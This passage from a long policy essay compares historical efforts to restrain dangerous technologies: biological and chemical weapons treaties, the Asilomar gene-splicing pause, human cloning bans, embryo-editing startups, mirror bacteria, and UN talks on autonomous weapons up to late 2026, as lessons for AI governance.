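Other American officials disagreed with the decision. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" the protocol. But American support might not have been enough, because some states wanted the protocol to end separate export controls on biotechnology, which the United States intended to keep.

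### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of its report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The report would set out plans for two new bodies, one to help members with peaceful biology and one to review scientific developments. Members were still settling what future discussions of verification might cover. The convention will have no inspectors for now, even if they agree on the whole report.

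Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The working group began its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a message to delegates that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. He also warned that advances in AI and biotechnology are making it easier to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

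### Chemical weapons: inspectors and their limits

By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. Mahley explained in 2001 that this was practical for chemical weapons because only a limited number of plants make the ingredients, and those plants need recognisable equipment. If inspectors learned of an undeclared plant of this kind, that alone would be suspicious.

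Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified that they destroyed all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. The two states with the largest stockpiles gave up a class of weapon under inspection, which neither has done with nuclear weapons. But chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, because modern armies have protective equipment and both countries still had nuclear weapons.

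Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when nerve gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It joined within weeks, under the threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

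The investigators took less than seven months to reach that conclusion, compared with thirteen years for Sverdlovsk. But Russia, Syria's ally, then used its Security Council veto to end their mandate, and the other members of the convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Inspections had made the violation much harder to deny without making it much easier to punish.

### Why most states seem to have complied

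CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the Biological Weapons Convention as weak, but observes that biological weapons did not become widespread. Nobody can be sure how many members complied, since nobody inspects them. South Africa, for example, had a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member. But no evidence has emerged of another programme on the Soviet scale.

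Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control suggests why a weak treaty might be enough for many states. If an unfinished weapon can't be detected (q = 0), a state complies when p × R ≥ p × G − k. With the earlier values of p = 0.1, R = 100 and k = 5, it complies if G, the gain from having the weapon, is at most 150. A government that saw little use for biological weapons would therefore comply without inspections, but one that valued them at 600, as in the earlier example, would cheat.

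American behaviour in the 1980s fits this explanation. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union every year of violating the convention, but it did not restart the American biological weapons programme, as it would have had to if the race argument were right. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, so matching the Soviet programme would have gained it little.

This makes the convention a poor guide to restraining a technology that governments expect to be decisive. The Soviet Union apparently valued biological weapons enough to break the treaty, and did so for nearly two decades with little risk that anyone could prove it. Governments and companies already value AI far more than most armies valued biological weapons.

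## Gene splicing, human cloning and embryo editing

Nuclear and biological weapons mattered mainly to governments. Restrictions on civilian biology are a closer test of commercial pressure, because researchers, companies and patients give something up. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human beings since the late 1990s, and there is still no confirmed case. Many countries also forbid pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, but since 2025 investors have funded companies that hope to sell embryo editing.

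### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford was preparing to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so the group agreed to wait. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how unexpected discoveries soon overtook this pause. Berg's student Janet Mertz found that a particular enzyme made splicing much easier, and by 1973 other Californian researchers were putting new genes into bacteria.

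Since one group could not hold back the field, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking all scientists to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, let them make toxins, or introduce DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but there was little reason to cheat, since few people could do the experiments yet and academics gain little from a discovery they cannot publish.

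In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that scientists should plan containment into every experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk. The most dangerous experiments, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins, remained off limits.

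In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines with four levels of containment. The lowest required good habits in an ordinary laboratory, and the highest required airlocks and sealed cabinets. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded research, though they also influenced private companies, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

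Competition put pressure on the rules almost at once. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were trying to copy the rat insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with approved material. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a British laboratory that had once studied germ warfare, because the rules required the highest level of containment. Genentech, founded in 1976, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which required much less containment. The rules changed how scientists did the work, and perhaps who succeeded first, but did not prevent the work.

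The NIH relaxed the guidelines in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as scientists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, and American regulators approved its insulin in 1982. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation there enabled commercial work rather than hindering it. One likely reason is that a company with a permit had less to fear from worried neighbours.

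The pause shows that scientists can coordinate quickly when few of them can do the work and they expect to resume it soon. It shows much less about economic pressure, because in 1974 nobody had a product to sell. The NIH guidelines did face pressure from investors, and the agency began to loosen them before the first drug reached the market. New evidence and commercial interest both favoured loosening, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

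The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the two. Scientists kept to a short voluntary pause, while the Soviet Union broke a permanent and legally binding ban. The participants' aims seem to have mattered more than whether the restriction was legally binding.

### Human cloning

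To clone an animal, biologists take the nucleus of one of its cells, which holds nearly all its DNA, and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. If the egg develops into an embryo, they transfer it to a surrogate mother. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

Governments reacted within weeks. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998. Britain passed its own ban in 2001. The US Congress never passed one. Nearly all its members opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to let scientists clone embryos for research.

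The same disagreement prevented a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child). The United States and the countries that sided with it wanted to ban research cloning as well, and neither side would accept the other's text. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration urging states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China, which both allowed research cloning, voted against it. Almost every country might have supported a ban on reproductive cloning if some had not insisted on banning research cloning too.

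There is still no confirmed human clone. A company called Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never allowed an independent DNA test. The most obvious reason for the lack of a confirmed clone is that cloning is dangerous. For years nobody could clone even a monkey. In January 2018 Chinese scientists announced two macaques cloned from the cells of a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogates. When they used cells from adult monkeys, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the only two babies died soon after birth. Anyone who wanted to clone an adult human would have had to expect dozens of failed pregnancies, and perhaps a baby who died soon after birth.

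These failures also shorten the period that counts as restraint. The bans go back almost thirty years, but for much of that time cloning a person was probably impossible. Scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and the cloned monkeys followed five years later. On that evidence, human cloning has been feasible for perhaps a decade, and even now it would cause terrible harm.

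Moral revulsion explains why the laws came so quickly and why respected scientists stayed away. Revulsion alone might not have been enough to hold back human cloning if the procedure had been safe. Many people also condemned in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, until the births of healthy babies made it ordinary. But revulsion and danger reinforce each other, because the bans and public opinion discourage the experiments that would make human cloning safer.

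Demand for human cloning is weak but probably not zero. Most infertile couples want a child related to both of them, or will accept donated eggs or sperm, so IVF is a good substitute. But some pet owners pay around $50,000 for a clone of a dead dog, and a few grieving parents would surely pay more for a clone of a child. Danger was probably the main restraint in the first two decades, while the laws stopped a small market from forming to serve desperate customers.

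### Editing embryos

Embryo editing has more potential customers. It involves changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child and the child's descendants inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Three children born from edited embryos are known, all from He's experiment, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

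He Jiankui's experiment showed that a single determined scientist could break the norm, but no rush of imitators followed. One reason is that the method is still unreliable. CRISPR can edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, leaving cells with different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not guarantee that the rest are correct. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that newer tools make far fewer unwanted changes in ordinary body cells, but researchers have done little testing of them in embryos.

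In the United States, the main barrier is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for roughly a decade. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. A company needs the FDA's permission to start a human trial, so the rider works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it every year. According to Jewish World Review, privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos as long as they do not try to start a pregnancy.

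In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy industry called for a ten-year global ban. They cited safety, a lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. They estimated that research into the risks would take much more than ten years. Their members also have a commercial reason for caution, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treatments that edit only a patient's own body.

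### Investors arrive

Three months later, the biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled Manhattan Project, the first company to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies (NPR, 2025). It later became Manhattan Genomics. Several other companies have entered the field.

| Company | Base | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | California | Stopped work in late 2025 after running out of money |
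| Manhattan Genomics | New York | Closed after about four months because its founders disagreed; Tie says she returned investors' money |
| Preventive | San Francisco | Has about $30 million; says it will establish safety before selling anything |
| Origin Genomics | New York | Tie's second company, launched in March 2026; testing its method on cells |
| Nucleus Genomics | New York | Sells embryo screening and funds editing research at Columbia University |

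Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to a reprint by the Center for Genetics and Society, Preventive's $30 million is the largest known investment in the field. Spending on AI is far larger, and Anthropic's share sale raised 2,700 times that amount.

The medical market is too small to explain even that investment. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos made by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing offers a clear benefit only if every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, found that this applied to fewer than a dozen American births a year. The companies hope to charge around $5,000 per embryo, so twelve customers would bring in $60,000. At $2 million each, about the price of some existing gene therapies, they would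 bring in $24 million. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples would pass sickle cell disease to all their children, but many of them could not afford IVF.

Investors who want a large return must therefore expect wider use. IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023. If the parents of one in ten of these babies paid $10,000 for editing, revenue would be $96 million a year. Some supporters openly want to make children taller or more intelligent. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a conference in 2025 that disease prevention offered no real benefit. It is doubtful that editing could raise intelligence much, because very many genes affect it.

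The companies have looked abroad for ways round the American ban. Bootstrap Bio considered adult trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Berry thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Preventive is more cautious in public. According to KQED, its founder has denied a report that the company had found a couple willing to take part. The founder also says the company will not bring a baby to term until it has shown that the technology is safe.

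Origin Genomics promises to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to a legal route through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. This looks difficult, since such laws usually cover only treatments that have passed a first trial, which the rider prevents. In September 2026 the company was still testing its technique on cells, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

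Patents add another obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans. A company might ignore that restriction abroad, but it would have trouble selling the service in any country that enforces the patents.

So far the norm has held even though investors have arrived, and it has also kept many of them away. Bootstrap Bio's founder said few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could make money. One investment firm stayed out for ethical reasons, and a founder of Manhattan Genomics thought legal uncertainty could discourage others, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. But the norm has faced this commercial pressure for little more than a year, and the companies have spent their money on laboratory work that the law allows. The pressure will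 be greater when one of them has a method it believes is safe.

Public opinion may not keep the restrictions in place then. In a 2020 survey that Undark describes, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depend heavily on the question. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley who opposes the companies, told the Financial Times that nobody can stop them.

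### Whether the payoff is too slow to matter

The Mechanize essay attributes the restraint on cloning to its slow payoff for national competitiveness. The length of the delay supports this explanation for governments. A clone or an edited child would need about 25 years to become a productive scientist or soldier, so no government has had reason to fear that a rival's clones would soon overtake it. At a 10% annual return, a $100 benefit that far off is worth only about $9 today.

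But a clinic collects its fee before the pregnancy begins, long before the child grows up, and the parents get what they paid for when the baby is born nine months later. Nucleus already charges $9,999 to screen embryos for traits that include IQ and baldness, and offers the service through more than 165 clinics. Parents evidently pay for advantages that their children may not enjoy for decades.

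Embryo editing, like cloning, would take a generation to strengthen a country, yet investors have put tens of millions of dollars into it. A slow national payoff therefore cannot be the whole reason that nobody sells human clones. Danger, law and the shortage of customers explain more. Restrictions on cloning and editing show that such limits can hold against a modest commercial incentive, but the objection is still right about rivalry between states, because no government has challenged these restrictions in the belief that its security was at stake.

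### Mirror bacteria: acting before anyone can build them

While a technology is new, governments can still shape it but know little about its effects. By the time they know more, too many people may depend on it for governments to change it. Philosophers call this the Collingridge dilemma. Some biologists are trying to avoid it by forbidding an organism before anyone can make it.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. All known organisms, for example, have right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Human immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals.

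In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned of these dangers, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

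The timing is better for mirror life than it was for nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the United Nations took up atomic energy only after Hiroshima, when many countries were already reluctant to give up the option of building a bomb. But mirror life is not yet a full case of restraint, because nobody could build it today. It also offers attackers and companies very little that would outweigh the danger to themselves, as in Grace's game where everyone loses if anyone builds.

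Governments have not turned the warning into a binding international rule. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have called for clear red lines and a global forum. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing policy recommendations. *Mirror Biology Research* (Society Speaks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the RAND Corporation still found no concerted effort to govern the field. Scientists may at least get better at noticing violations, since *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

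Deciding where to draw the line is harder than agreeing that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down more slowly. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in Geneva where the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. One candidate is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists already treat it as a line nobody should cross. A ban there would take effect well before anyone could assemble a living mirror cell, but drug developers would have to give up what might be a much cheaper way to produce mirror-molecule drugs.

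## Autonomous weapons: the international talks since 2014

Diplomats first met to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Like the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria, they hoped governments would act before the technology existed. Twelve years later, armies are using weapons with some autonomy in several wars, and governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The case closely resembles that of transformative AI, because the weapons depend on AI software and the leading states are largely the same.

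### Where the line falls

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A person still has to switch it on, and the dispute is about how much that person should be allowed to leave to the machine. A guided missile that follows a target chosen by a pilot falls outside the definition. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on its own, because sailors would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone, developed in the late 1980s, circles over an area chosen by its operator and dives at any enemy radar it detects.

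On a plain reading, the definition of autonomous weapons covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy. Banning everything it covers would therefore outlaw equipment that navies have relied on for decades, and few governments want that. A very narrow definition would restrict too little. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that combined five features, including killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so governments would give up as little under this ban as under the imaginary treaty on cargo submarines.

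Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, and three of them are wrong. The officer has a minute to judge each target, and most officers would soon start approving everything. This weapon falls outside the definition, but the officer's approval does little to catch mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross therefore asks for "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments interpret in different ways.

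Autonomy is also hard to inspect. A software update can turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that chooses its own targets, so counting drones doesn't show which ones are autonomous. Inspectors could read the code, but the army could change it after they left. Showing them the code would also be dangerous, because an enemy who knew how the software recognises a tank could learn how to disguise one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat and would learn a lot of militarily useful information while trying. Records of who approved each strike might help investigators after a war, but the army under investigation would hold them.

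### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments add separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members, which include the main arms producers, decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. The rule is meant to produce treaties that all the members accept and that would therefore cover the armies that matter most, but it also lets any one member block such a treaty.

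After three years of informal meetings, a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because a machine cannot be held to account. The principles added no new prohibitions. Members hold a review conference every five years, and at the one in 2021 they could not agree to start treaty negotiations.

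The experts then drafted what they called elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be a treaty. Under the draft, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war, such as those unable to tell soldiers from civilians. They would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting the area and time in which a weapon could search for targets.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted a text in September 2026, after talks led by the Netherlands. The text included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the experts had reached agreement partly by weakening the text. Magnus Løvold, who follows the talks for Lex International, described it as heavily watered down.

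### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the question to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Each autumn since 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly has then voted on it. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

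| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In 2026 the committee's resolution won 163 votes, according to the headline count in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaigns for a treaty. Support has therefore stayed high without growing much, and small changes from year to year can reflect which states were present to vote. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise between the two votes of 2024 to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that had not voted yes in committee.

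The resolutions are not binding, and they asked for little. The first requested a report on governments' views. The second set up talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The third urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

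The list of countries that withheld support is more informative than the vote totals. In the 2023 committee vote on requesting a report, Russia and India were among the five opponents, and China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye were among the eight that abstained, according to the United Nations record. These six countries include several of the world's main makers of military drones. The United States voted in favour, but its position on military AI had hardened by 2025, when it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a separate resolution that only arranged informal discussions of the subject. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported.

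### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were members and had voted in favour, they would have exceeded the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

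Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. A dozen states had even backed a one-year deadline. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

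Supporters made a series of concessions overnight. They replaced the proposed protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which members would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3.30 the text contained neither. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said there were no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

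The members decided that the group of experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members did not authorise treaty negotiations and will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. Any member can still block it then.

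Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The legal argument has some force, since attacking civilians with any weapon is already a crime. But applying those laws depends on a commander being able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do, which is less certain when software chooses the target.

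Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The members agreed to more than they had before, but the result is very close to what the experts had been doing for years, and the word "elaborate" does not commit Russia or the United States to anything they had previously refused.

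### What armies were buying

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, lists Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars among the conflicts where armies use autonomous weapons, mainly drones. That description probably overstates the autonomy, because a person steers most military drones by radio. In Ukraine, however, both sides have a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres before the target.

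One remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone to it even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100. Each hit would cost about $3,300 without guidance, at a 15% success rate, and $800 with it, at 75%. An army that refused the software would pay about four times as much per hit and need five times as many drones.

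Terminal guidance does not make a drone autonomous in the strict sense, because the pilot has chosen the target. But the next step is small, since a drone that can recognise the tank its pilot marked can also search for one that nobody has marked. A single soldier could then launch dozens at once. Armies may be holding back mainly because the software makes too many mistakes, including attacks on their own side, and a better model would remove that obstacle.

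Military drone purchases have grown quickly. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. The US Department of Defense asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year. In December 2025 the department also began a programme worth about $1 billion to buy small attack drones, with tens of thousands due in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. These figures include many drones that need a pilot. Governments don't publish a separate count of weapons that can choose their own targets, and software updates would soon make any such count out of date.

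American policy permits autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that these weapons allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. Although the directive names officials who can refuse a weapon, it is an internal rule that the department can rewrite without outside approval.

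China showed uncrewed aircraft designed to fly beside fighter jets at its military parade in September 2025, and it is developing drone swarms. It does not publish what it spends on them. American officials have cited China as the reason for their own programmes. In August 2023 they announced the best known of these, Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Defense Department wanted the weapons but struggled to buy and integrate them, so the delay was not a result of restraint. Slow progress in a weapons programme is therefore not always evidence that norms work.

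### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He presented the agreement as separate from the competition between the two countries, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

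The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by contrast, quotes no joint commitment on weapons. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning military use. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments had also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

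Bessent left the agreement's scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major actions, without defining "major". In another version, no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered 500 drones to attack an armoured division and the software picked all 500 targets, the general would have complied, because a human being launched the operation. On that reading, the agreement would permit every autonomous weapon now in use. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also has no provision for checking compliance.

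The promise may still have some value. Leaders who have made it in public would find it a little harder to automate the decision to start a war, and officials can now build on its wording. But no president wants a computer to start a war without permission, so the promise prevents little that either side wanted to do.

The same is true of the earlier statements on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is at least much clearer than "major military actions", because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and a launch is a single identifiable act.

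A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may be tempted to automate even nuclear retaliation, so that it can respond without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, but reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. Russia has not joined other nuclear powers in committing to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

A 2025 UN resolution went further and called for human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communications, including any parts that use AI. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American vote did not strictly contradict the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not other possible uses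 of AI, such as analysing early warnings or recommending a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on such a recommendation.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The CCW has succeeded before. In October 1995, under the same consensus rule, its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The weapons were feasible. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Army cancelled that project in the month the protocol was adopted, which suggests the protocol had some effect. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the protocol, and no army is known to have made regular use of such a weapon in the three decades since.

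Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, though. Blinding lasers work badly in smoke and fog, a soldier with a rifle can already disable an enemy, and the prospect of thousands of blinded veterans horrified armies as well as the public. The protocol also lets armies keep using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors. It restricts the use and transfer of blinding lasers but doesn't forbid research. Its success shows that acting early can work, even with the great powers and without inspectors, when a weapon adds little to what armies have, but autonomous drones already add a lot.

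Landmines are closer to autonomous weapons in military value. They are a cheap way to slow an invading army, but they stay in the ground after wars and mostly kill civilians. When the CCW's members agreed only to restrict them in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. They finished the treaty in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined. Those states destroyed over 50 million stored mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the United States used very few mines for decades.

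For more than 26 years after the treaty took effect, no member left. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed the threat they faced, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to withdraw during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

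All five states that left border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. This fits the race argument well, since members kept the ban while they felt safe, and those most exposed to a rival outside it left when they no longer did. Finland had kept the ban for fourteen years. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals. Most other members have stayed too, though many face no invasion that mines would help to stop.

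Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons must now negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines. They could probably agree on a treaty within a few years. It might make some weapons harder to sell and set a standard that outsiders find awkward to ignore, as the landmine ban did. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and members who expected to fight a state outside the treaty would have the same reason to leave as Finland had to leave the landmine ban.

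States could also abandon a limit on autonomous weapons faster than they could abandon the ban on landmines. A state that has destroyed its landmines needs factories and many months to replace them, and the treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, so its neighbours have warning. An army that has agreed to keep a person in charge of every strike may already own the drones, and could remove the person's role with a software update as soon as a war began.

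## Export controls on encryption and on AI chips

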